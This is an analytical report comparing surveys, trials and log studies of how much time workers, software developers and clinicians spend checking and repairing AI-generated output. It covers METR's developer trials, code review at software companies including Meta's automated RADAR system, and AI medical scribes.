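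Hinds and colleagues also report a figure of 37%, but theirs is the share of all time spent with AI that goes to botsitting. Permenter and Bindels estimate that finance teams lose 26% of the time AI saves to reconstructing how it reached its results. Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, also reports 26%, but as the share of their time using AI that 300 owners and executives of small and medium-sized businesses spend on rework, according to a survey by the technology site Tech.co. That is 16 minutes in every hour, but the weekly total depends on how many hours the owners use AI, which is unknown. It would be 80 minutes for an owner who uses AI five hours a week and about four and a half hours for one who uses it 17 hours.

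The table compares the surveys. Workday reports its hours as 1.5 weeks a year for a "highly engaged" employee, or about an hour and a quarter a week, assuming 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

| Survey | What respondents counted | Hours per week | Published percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Fixing poor AI output from other people | about 1.25 | 37% of time saved |
| Foxit (desk workers) | Checking AI output | 3.8 | none |
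| Boulette (Zapier) | Revising or redoing AI output | 4.5 | none |
| Hinds and colleagues (Glean) | Supplying information, checking, debugging and cleaning up | 6.4 | 37% of time spent with AI |
| Permenter and Bindels (Sage) | Checking output from AI or other automated systems, perhaps by a whole team | 12.9 | 26% of time saved, for reconstructing the AI's reasoning only |
| Mousicos (Tech.co) | Reviewing, editing and fact-checking | not given | 26% of time using AI |

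The same answers to the Glean survey could let a vendor or a critic describe the burden as anything from 5.5% to 58%, depending on which hours they count and what they compare them with. The survey's 6.4 hours are 37% of the time people spend with AI, 58% of the time they say it saves, and 16% of a 40-hour week. If only the 2.2 hours of supervision count, those percentages fall to 13%, 20% and 5.5%.

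### Checking passed on to colleagues

When people don't check AI output, someone else may have to. In September 2025, BetterUp, a workplace consulting firm, and the Stanford Social Media Lab published a survey of 1,150 full-time American employees about *workslop*, meaning AI-made content that looks like good work but does little to move a task forward. Accounting Today reports that 40% had received some in the previous month. About 40% of it passed between peers, 18% went from staff to their managers, and 16% came from managers or people above them. According to 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*, recipients rated the sender as less creative, capable and reliable than before.

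These answers show that many people believe they are cleaning up after colleagues' use of AI. But recipients had to judge for themselves which work was AI-made, and colleagues also sent each other bad reports before 2022. Without knowing how much poor work people received then, we can't tell from the 40% how much AI has added. A newer figure has the same weakness. *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), a November article on the Israeli news site Walla, reports on an international study in which about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output.

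In the Glean survey, on average, 39% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked, and 12% said they knowingly deliver output they believe is wrong. The share who deliver work they hadn't fully checked was lower in professional services (28%) and healthcare (32%), where mistakes can harm clients or patients, and higher in construction (42%). Hinds and colleagues give more prominence to a 69% figure, which they describe as the share of AI users who deliver work they haven't reviewed, don't understand or couldn't defend. But that figure also includes people who use unapproved tools or have blamed AI for their own mistakes, and neither means that they skipped a check.

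No survey measures all the time that AI output takes to check and repair. Foxit's survey compares the time each person saves with the time that person spends checking, but leaves out the time of whoever receives the work. Workday's survey counts the recipients' time but not the time users spend checking. To estimate net time saved for a whole workforce, a survey would have to ask about both, along with repair, and make clear whether the reported savings already subtract that time.

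### The sponsors and their remedies

Each sponsor sells something that would reduce the burden its survey found. Sage recommends AI that shows its reasoning and says it builds such AI. Glean sells software that gives AI systems access to a company's internal information. *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), Glean's press release about its survey, says that a lack of context reduces the gains. Boulette reports that 97% of workers with "AI orchestration tools" say AI makes them more productive, and Zapier sells such tools. Workday recommends spending more on staff skills and updating job descriptions. Its chief information officer, Johnson, calls the lost 37% "hidden potential" in *Transforming the Friction of AI Into Flow*.

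This doesn't mean that the companies invented their numbers. Independent polling firms did most of the fieldwork, academics from several universities co-wrote the Glean study, and it was probably inconvenient for Foxit to report that its customers' staff gain almost nothing from AI. But the sponsors chose what to count and which result to put in the headline, and a larger burden of checking helps to sell a remedy. Sage's release says that more than half of organisations would pay more for AI that shows how it reaches decisions. According to IDC's brief, only about 17% would pay a premium of 20% to 49% and around 4% would pay more than that, and IDC sees no broad willingness yet to pay large premiums.

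The published accounts also contain inconsistencies. The Sage release says that 63% of the finance respondents were in North America, but IDC's brief lists 1,045 there out of 2,275, which is 46%. Workday writes on one page that 77% of a group of heavy users check AI output more rigorously than human work, and on another that 77% of daily users check it with the same rigour or more. The second wording would include people who check AI output just as they check human work.

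Workday reported that only 14% of employees consistently get net-positive outcomes from AI. It sorted respondents into four groups by whether their time saved and their time spent fixing AI output were high or low, and the 14% appear to be the group with high savings and little fixing. The figure could therefore exclude employees who save time overall, such as someone who saves three hours and spends one hour on fixes.

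All these surveys share weaknesses that better wording would not remove. Respondents must remember a typical week and then imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI. None of the surveys has a control group of comparable people doing the same work without AI. Where researchers have timed software developers at work, the developers' estimates have been wrong even about whether AI made them faster. Sage and Workday also had to calculate averages from the midpoints of ranges, but a range such as "30 hours or more" has no midpoint.

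The samples are likely to lean the other way, towards people for whom AI works. Workday and Zapier surveyed only people who already use AI or encounter it in their jobs. Someone who tried it, found the checking wasn't worth the trouble and went back to working without it would not have qualified for Zapier's survey.

### People who check more also report saving more

In three of the surveys, people who do more checking or rework report larger gains. In the Zapier survey, employees with AI training spent an average of five hours a week on cleanup, and 94% said AI made them more productive. Employees without training spent two hours, and 69% said AI made them more productive. In the Tech.co survey, 59% of owners who spent under five minutes on rework per hour of AI use, the lowest amount, saved only two hours a week. Among owners who saved more than 20 hours a week, 13% spent at least 55 minutes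 of every hour on rework. In the Glean survey, people who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for people who reported little gain.

Most of the pattern in Zapier's survey probably reflects how much people use AI. Someone who has AI draft ten reports a week will save more time than someone who asks for one, and will also have more to correct. Boulette makes this point about the untrained workers, who probably have little to clean up because they hardly use the tools. The results by type of work also fit this explanation. Zapier's respondents most often named data analysis as the work that needs the most cleanup, and a large Korean survey found the largest time savings in problem-solving and data analysis.

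The amount of use explains the other two surveys less easily, because both measure rework as a share of time spent with AI. People who check carefully may use AI for more valuable work, which would make checking a cause of their savings. They may also have harder tasks, where both the savings and the checking are larger. Or some people may give high answers to every question about hours. Tech.co's result is also uncertain because the survey had only 300 respondents. If 30 of them saved more than 20 hours a week, 13% of that group would be about four people.

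Glean accepts in *The hidden work of making AI usable* that some of this work is worthwhile, such as checking a high-stakes analysis. So an employer who tried to raise net savings by telling people to spend less time checking could get more errors and no more useful work.

### Surveys by people who don't sell AI

The Korean survey is the best independent check on the companies' figures. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, by Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh (2026), uses a survey of 5,512 Korean workers conducted between 19 May and 17 June 2025. Suh and Oh chose and weighted the sample to represent the country's workforce by occupation, age and sex. Respondents gave the hours they actually worked, without breaks, picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation, and estimated how AI had changed the time each task took.

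This design asks people how much the time for a whole task changed, and most people would count checking a draft as part of the task. Their answers should therefore be closer to net time saved than a general estimate of hours saved would be, but they can't show how much of the remaining time went to checking.

Working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, among people who had used AI in the previous week. Across the whole workforce, including people who don't use AI, it fell by 1.4%. About half of the users saw almost no change, a few saved more than 20%, and some said their work now took longer. Suh and Oh suggest that the extra time went to learning the tools, writing prompts and fitting AI into existing processes.

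These savings are much smaller than those in the Glean survey, where respondents reported saving about 11 hours a week. Even after subtracting all 6.4 hours of botsitting, 4.6 hours remain, or 11.5% of a 40-hour week. The samples explain part of the difference, because Suh and Oh included manual and service workers, while Hinds and colleagues chose people who work mostly on computers. The wording probably matters too. According to Newport's *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken*, Rebecca Hinds, the Glean study's lead author, has said that workers who report 11 hours leave out time spent waiting for AI systems to finish. The Korean workers also answered before OpenAI released GPT-5, so their 3.8% may be too low for today's systems.

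Even 3.8% may overstate the gain, because people can save time by doing less. Suh and Oh asked respondents to rate their current output on each task, counting their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved more time did not produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time for leisure at work. But 36% of users said their output had fallen, and 40% of that group said they were not used to the tools.

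Experiments on particular tasks find larger effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of AI research, cites studies in which AI raised output by 50% in marketing, and productivity by 26% in software development and 14% to 15% in customer support. A gain on one task shrinks when averaged over a week that also includes meetings, phone calls and other work. The review finds the largest gains in structured work whose output is easy to monitor, as one would expect if checking limits how much time AI can save.

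Surveys from autumn 2026 suggest that some employers are already filling the saved time. In October, the polling company Pollfish surveyed 1,068 full-time American workers with computer-based jobs for Hubstaff, which makes time-tracking software. *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 46% of the AI users said their employer expected them to handle more work after they started using AI, and 26% put saved time into additional tasks. A global survey also found workloads expanding, according to *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026). In a Gallup survey published in November, frequent AI users said they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). The effort people saved on writing may have gone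 into checking, but the survey doesn't show whether it did.

Employers may assign extra work based on the time AI saves without subtracting the time spent checking its output. If a manager hears that AI saves each person 11 hours and assigns 11 more hours of work, workers would have to work longer or check less, because they say they spend 6.4 hours making the output usable. Glean reports that 74% of workers at organisations that measure only productivity admit to at least one of the careless behaviours in its survey, compared with 64% at organisations that also measure quality.

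## Software development: screen recordings, trials and code review

Software developers work almost entirely on screens, which researchers can record, and their tools log who proposed each change, who reviewed it and when it went into the product. Researchers can therefore watch people check AI output instead of asking them to remember a typical week. They have used screen recordings, randomized trials and code review records, each of which captures a different part of the work.

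### Labelling a recording

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 21 programmers to complete coding tasks with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types. Each programmer then reviewed a recording of their session and labelled what they had been doing, using the researchers' list of common activities. The programmers spent an average of 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying Copilot's suggestions, according to Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*.

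The programmers also kept checking suggestions after accepting them. A coding tool can easily log how many suggestions people accept, but that count is a poor measure of checking time, because someone may accept a suggestion in a second and then spend minutes checking whether it is right.

The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the programmers remembered what they were thinking. A recording of someone looking at a half-written function doesn't show whether they were judging a suggestion or planning the next step. Nobody else could have labelled the recordings more accurately, but the programmers may have been guessing.

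The study also had no comparison group. Some of the 22.4% probably replaced time the programmers would otherwise have spent working out the code themselves, so not all of it is time added by using AI. The researchers suggested in *Reading Between the Lines* that a later study could measure how long the same tasks take with Copilot turned off. They also noted that they had studied only one version of Copilot, from 2022.

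Recordings and direct observation can capture checks made in other programs, which a tool's own logs leave out. Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists analyse tissue images with Claude Science, an AI system that writes and runs the analysis code. Four of them switched to a separate image viewer, 17 times in all, because the static pictures from Claude Science didn't let them inspect the cells properly.

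### A trial with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the AI-testing organisation METR, compared work with and without AI, a comparison Mozannar and colleagues lacked. Their trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had sixteen experienced developers list 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years. The tasks took two hours on average. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Because the developers listed the tasks first, they could not make AI look more productive by splitting AI-assisted work into more tasks.

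On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in the first half of 2025. They could choose not to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

By the developers' own time records, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% cut and machine-learning experts a 38% cut.

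The developers also reported those times themselves, writing down after each task how long it had taken, and the 19% comes from these entries. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, as predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, because that meant imagining how the same task would have gone with AI instead of without it, or the reverse. Survey respondents face the same difficulty, and would probably give better answers if asked how long particular tasks had taken that day, some done with AI and some without.

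The misjudgement may itself have slowed developers down. Becker and colleagues point out that one would expect AI to do no harm, since developers could stop using it if they noticed it slowing a task down. But those who believed it was helping had no reason to stop.

To see how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, using 27 kinds of activity. They discarded faulty recordings, tasks on which someone had broken the rules about AI, and tasks whose recorded length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. On the 44 tasks with usable recordings where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

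The 9% of time spent reviewing and cleaning up is too small to explain the slowdown. In the 100-minute example, it comes to about 11 of the 119 minutes, so the task would still have taken about 108 minutes without it. Developers also spent time prompting and waiting, and the recordings showed them idle for somewhat longer when they could use AI.

But the 9% doesn't cover all verification labor. It leaves out running tests, because the researchers labelled testing and debugging as a separate activity, whoever had written the code. It also includes repair, since cleaning up AI code means changing it. Some of the effort went into output that nobody used. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's attempts, and one reported wasting at least an hour on a task before deleting everything the AI had done. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. The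 22.4% from the Copilot study includes time spent thinking and comes from a different tool and different tasks, so the two figures don't show that checking shrank between 2022 and 2025.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the 19% slowdown to other settings. These developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they had done before. Experts can check code quickly, but they can also write it quickly, which leaves less time for AI to save. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict, partly unwritten standards, so the AI often broke conventions that only the developers knew. The researchers thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

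### Why the second trial gave no firm number

METR (2026) reported in February on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using coding agents, AI systems such as Claude Code that edit files, run tests and work for long periods without input. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

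Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest. Its main reason is that the trial missed the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

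In a made-up example, a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 10%. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of 67%.

The 67% may be misleading as well. The developer might never have attempted the 20-hour tasks without AI, in which case AI didn't save 36 hours. Some developers told METR that agents had changed the kinds of tasks they took on. A trial limited to tasks people would do anyway would miss this new work, but counting all the time it would have taken by hand as time saved would overstate the saving.

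Other problems also made the comparison less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Some also said the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had used AI. METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. The results are times for whole tasks, so they don't show whether the share of time spent checking has changed since the first trial.

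### Timing people who run several agents

Some developers also told METR that it was hard to report how long a task took, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. This problem affects any measure that records a start and end time for each task.

Suppose a developer hands three tasks to three agents. Writing each prompt takes 5 minutes, each agent then works for 40 minutes, and checking each result takes 15 minutes. Each task would take 45 minutes by hand. The developer writes the prompts in the first 15 minutes. The agents finish at minutes 45, 50 and 55, and the developer checks their work one result at a time until minute 90. The time per task depends on what the stopwatch measures:

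| What the stopwatch measures | Minutes per task | Compared with 45 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| From starting the prompt to finishing the check | 70 on average (60, 70 and 80) | 56% longer |
| The whole session, divided by three | 30 | 33% shorter |
| Only the minutes the developer spent on the task | 20 | 56% shorter |

The 70 minutes matter to someone waiting for the result, but an employer cares about the developer's time, which is between 20 and 30 minutes per task, depending on what the developer did in the free half hour between the last prompt and the first check. Net time saved counts human time, so it should be calculated from one of these lower figures. A developer who writes down when each task began and ended would report 70 minutes and seem to have lost time.

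In this example the developer needs 20 minutes for each extra task, so they can handle at most 24 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. Any further finished work waits in a queue. Even with three agents, the second result waits 10 minutes to be checked and the third waits 20. The developer also has to recall what each task was about before checking it, and stopwatch timing can't separate that effort from the check.

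Overlapping tasks can also bias the comparison with working by hand. If the developer spends the free half hour on a task for which the trial forbids AI, each agent that finishes may interrupt that work. The hand-done task then takes longer than it otherwise would, which makes AI look better.

Screen recordings would still work if the person labelling them noted the task as well as the activity for each stretch. METR is considering a trial that assigns each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. Researchers could then compare everything each developer finished in a week, so overlaps between a developer's tasks would no longer matter. But METR expects that even more developers would refuse to take part and that an effect would be harder to detect.

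### Checking moves to the reviewer

On most software teams, a colleague reviews a change before the team merges it into the shared code. The author submits the change as a *pull request*, and the reviewer comments on it, asks for corrections or approves it. METR's first trial counted the time that authors spent responding to reviewers but not the reviewers' own time, so it would have missed any checking that AI moved from authors to reviewers.

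*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this shift at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, and the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI.

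The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company relied on AI reviewers to deal with much of the increase:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
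| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The load per reviewer includes pull requests that nobody reviewed. The number of human-reviewed pull requests per reviewer rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89 ÷ 1.5). The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

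The company's records don't show whether a reviewer who approved without comment had read every line and found nothing wrong, or had clicked the button without reading. This is the main weakness of review logs as a measure of checking.

The researchers also compared pull requests that the company had labelled AI-authored with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. They also waited about 15% longer for that review and attracted about 9% more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. Developers chose when to use AI, so the label may partly reflect how hard the work was.

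### Why a longer wait doesn't mean more work

The extra 20% is a measure of *latency*, the time between two events, whether or not anyone is working. If a reviewer comments at 4 p.m. on Friday and the author replies at 10 a.m. on Monday, the review has lasted 66 hours, but they may have spent ten minutes on it. Busier reviewers also take longer to come back to each pull request, even if they spend no more time reading it.

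Latency can fall even when reviewing gets no faster. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied took more than about 66 hours to go from first commit (the first saved version of the code) to merging. This time fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests went through a review with written comments. Among those that did, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the increase in AI use.

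The share of pull requests at the company that *reverted* (undid) earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. The revert rate wouldn't include escaped defects that take months to appear or only make the code harder to work with later, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the change.

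### What reviewers report

Surveys can at least show whether reviewers feel the extra load. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 between July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code. That total includes code written by people, which developers already reviewed before AI, so it doesn't measure the extra work.

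The developers also compared reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted coding. Keeping up had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Of the respondents, 47% now more often did reviews that were less thorough than they wanted, and 19% did so less often. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These comparisons rely on memory, though the respondents had experienced both periods. About 9% of the people the researchers contacted responded, and those with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to answer.

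Respondents who used AI to review code found it slightly harder to keep up with reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because people with long queues are more likely to use it. Still, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Of the respondents who answered questions about AI-generated review comments, 89% checked whether the comments were valid, so AI reviewers also produce output that people have to check.

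A reviewer's workload depends partly on what the author has already done. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject AI-authored pull requests outright, but they were more willing to review one if it had a limited scope, a clear reason and evidence of testing, and if a person was ready to answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct them, which the researchers call "reviewability debt". Many respondents did not consider tests that the AI wrote for its own code sufficient. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no such difference, so the effect may depend on who the authors are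 and how well they know the project.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human review comments per line of code had fallen in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew. This is an even rougher proxy for human attention than review coverage, because AI tends to write longer code and may remove the small errors that reviewers used to comment on. The researchers propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help. Such an audit would test whether checking the code had helped them understand it, which time measurements cannot show.

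### Meta's trials of AI fixes

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, has recorded reviewing time more directly. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, describe a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a *patch*, a small code change that does what the reviewer asked for. The tool was meant to save authors' time. Before releasing it widely, Meta ran a randomized trial to make sure that it didn't slow down reviews, and measured three kinds of time:

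- *time in review*, when a change is waiting for a reviewer or a reviewer is working on it
- *time spent*, when reviewers have the page for that change open and are looking at it
- *wall-clock time*, from when the author publishes the change until the review closes, including the author's corrections

In the first trial, in October and November 2024, some reviews showed patches written by GPT-4o and others showed none. With patches, time in review rose by 5.5%, time spent by 5.5% or 6.7% (the paper gives both figures), and wall-clock time by 3%, though the wall-clock increase could have been chance. Reviewers said they felt they had to read and vet every AI patch before approving a change, even though they had only asked the author to fix something. The delay was longer when more patches appeared, including when reviewers only looked at them without accepting or rejecting them.

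Of the three measures, time spent is the closest to checking time, but it includes all the reviewing done on the page and may miss a reviewer who opens the code in another program. Meta reported only percentage changes. If a review takes ten minutes, 6.7% is about 40 seconds, which matters little to one reviewer but adds up at a company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day.

Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, but continued to show them in full to authors. In a second randomized trial, none of the three times differed significantly from those in reviews without patches, and the estimated increase in time spent was 1.2%. Authors applied patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.7% in the first trial.

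The new design probably removed duplicate work, because the author has to judge a patch anyway before applying it. Authors applied only about a fifth of the patches they saw, so reviewers in the first trial had mostly checked code that nobody would use. They may also have caught some bad patches, which none of the measures would have shown. With a similar tool at Google, reviewers are asked to approve a fix before the author sees it, and Maddila and colleagues question whether they should have to.

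### What automated review replaces

Meta's next step was to remove the human reviewer from some changes altogether. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and that the number of significant lines in each change by a person roughly doubled. A falling share of changes got a review within 24 hours. Meta's response was a system called RADAR, which puts most of the changes it handles through four kinds of checks:

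1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that comes under financial-reporting law, and sources of automated changes without a good safety record.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in Meta's live products. By default, a change by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. For AI sources with a good record, the limit can be the safest 50%.
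3. A language model reads the code. It approves the change only if every part falls into a safe category, such as deleting unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
4. Automatic tests and similar checks have to pass.

Changes that fail go to a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and more than 331,000 of them have entered Meta's code through the system. Meta's engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and their incident rate was one-fiftieth that of other changes. Their median review time was 35% shorter than that of human-reviewed changes. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by more than 330%. A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

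RADAR only accepts changes that Meta already expects to be safe, so its low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do. A fair comparison would use similar low-risk changes that people had reviewed. Adams and colleagues describe their evidence as observational. Meta could settle the question by sending a random sample of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and comparing how many faults each method let through, much as it did with the patches.

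RADAR replaces the reviewer's reading and approval for the changes it accepts. It doesn't replace the other purposes of review, which are to judge whether a change was worth making and to keep up with how the code is developing. Many of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to give up the second of these. People also have to vet the sources of automated changes, set the risk limits and investigate incidents, and RADAR's results don't include this work.

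It is also unknown how much checking time RADAR saves, because Adams and colleagues report waiting time and the number of changes but not how long reviewers would have spent on them. If reviewers had been approving most of these low-risk changes in under a minute, automating them would free few hours, even if there were many. Reviewers would still spend most of their time on the larger, riskier changes that RADAR leaves to them.

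## Medicine: drafted notes, messages and reports

Clinicians do much of their paperwork in an electronic health record, the software that stores a hospital's or clinic's patient notes, test results and messages. The software logs what each user opens, types and sends, so researchers can time thousands of clinicians without recording their screens. But the logs measure typing time much more accurately than reading time, and checking a draft is mostly reading.

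### What the record's clock counts

Many studies use the record vendor's own measure of active time, which stops counting after five seconds without activity, as *Comparison of Work Patterns Between Physicians and Advanced Practice Practitioners* explains. Suppose a doctor types a note for four minutes without a pause, and the log records four minutes. With an AI draft, the same doctor reads for three minutes and scrolls every twenty seconds. If the clock restarts at each scroll and stops five seconds later, it records about 45 seconds. The log then shows a saving of more than three minutes, although the doctor saved only one. Real systems may count scrolling more generously, but any clock that depends on activity will overstate the time saved by a tool that replaces typing with reading.

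Researchers can also use time stamps to calculate the time between two events, such as a doctor opening a message and clicking "reply". These intervals include silent reading, but also phone calls and other interruptions, so researchers usually discard very long ones. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study, excluded reading times above ten minutes and writing times above six, about 4% of messages in each case. Most of those were probably interruptions, but some may have been the most careful checks in the sample, such as a doctor reading through old letters before answering.

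Both methods miss any time a doctor spends thinking away from the screen, replaying a recording in another program or asking a colleague a question. They also can't show whether someone with a note open was checking it or adding to it. The logs are fairly reliable about when things happened. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared them with observers' notes from 101 visits, and the two sources agreed closely on when staff logged in and out. It is harder to establish what the minutes mean, and researchers don't always define the time they measure. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found 58 articles that measured active time, of which only 34 described or referred to a definition of it.

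### Visit notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its competitor Nabla, or their usual way of working for two months from November 2024. Compared with the control group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could have been chance.

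Nabla saved a small amount of time per note. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the average time per note fell from 4:30 to 3:49 (minutes and seconds) in the Nabla group and from 4:22 to 4:04 in the control group, a difference of about 23 seconds. The Nabla group's average covers all visits, but physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of them. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds for each.

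Physicians' reported workload didn't match the time they saved. DAX saved no measurable time, but its users reported a drop of 39.9 points relative to the control group on a 400-point scale of task load. Nabla did save time, and its users reported a drop of 31.7 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A scribe may spare doctors the strain of remembering a visit until they have time to write it up, which time logs wouldn't measure.

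Studies without randomization mostly found larger savings:

- In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians in a pilot spent 1.8 minutes less on notes per appointment than a comparison group between July and September 2024. Their after-hours documentation did not differ.
- Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted scribes. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments.
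- In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, which covers 100 emergency clinicians, documentation during the shift fell by 72.6 seconds per patient and documentation after the shift rose by 9.1 seconds. About an eighth of the saving therefore came back as work after hours.

In Rotenstein's data, total time in the record fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the fall in documentation time. Clinicians may have spent the difference elsewhere in the record, perhaps looking up facts to check a draft. This is a guess, because the two confidence intervals overlap, and in the pilot that saved 1.8 minutes in notes, total time fell by more (2.4 minutes).

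A randomized trial that introduced the AI scribe in stages also found that it saved time. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, with no loss of note quality.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) used observers instead of logs. Five trained observers timed nine clinicians through 169 consultations at a Singapore medical centre, some with a scribe and some without. Documentation took 5.3 minutes per consultation without the scribe and 4.5 minutes with it. Unlike the logs, observers don't stop timing after five seconds when a doctor is reading, so at least part of the saving is real. But the total time per patient, including preparation, hardly changed (13.7 minutes against 13.2, a difference that could be chance). With the scribe,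 clinicians spent more of the consultation looking at the patient.

All these figures cover the whole job of documenting a visit, so they don't show how much time went to checking the draft. Sometimes a second person does part of the work. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes a Massachusetts programme that combined an AI draft with a human virtual scribe, and clinicians there worked less after hours. The clinicians' logs would not include the scribe's time, which any calculation of net time saved should count.

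### What the drafts get wrong

Saving a minute or so per note is worthwhile only if clinicians still catch the errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in 565 notes that no clinician had edited. Three commercial scribes had produced them from 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted. One AI model searched the notes for candidate errors. Two models from different companies then read each note with its transcript and tried to refute every important candidate, and a third model settled their disagreements. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one of these.

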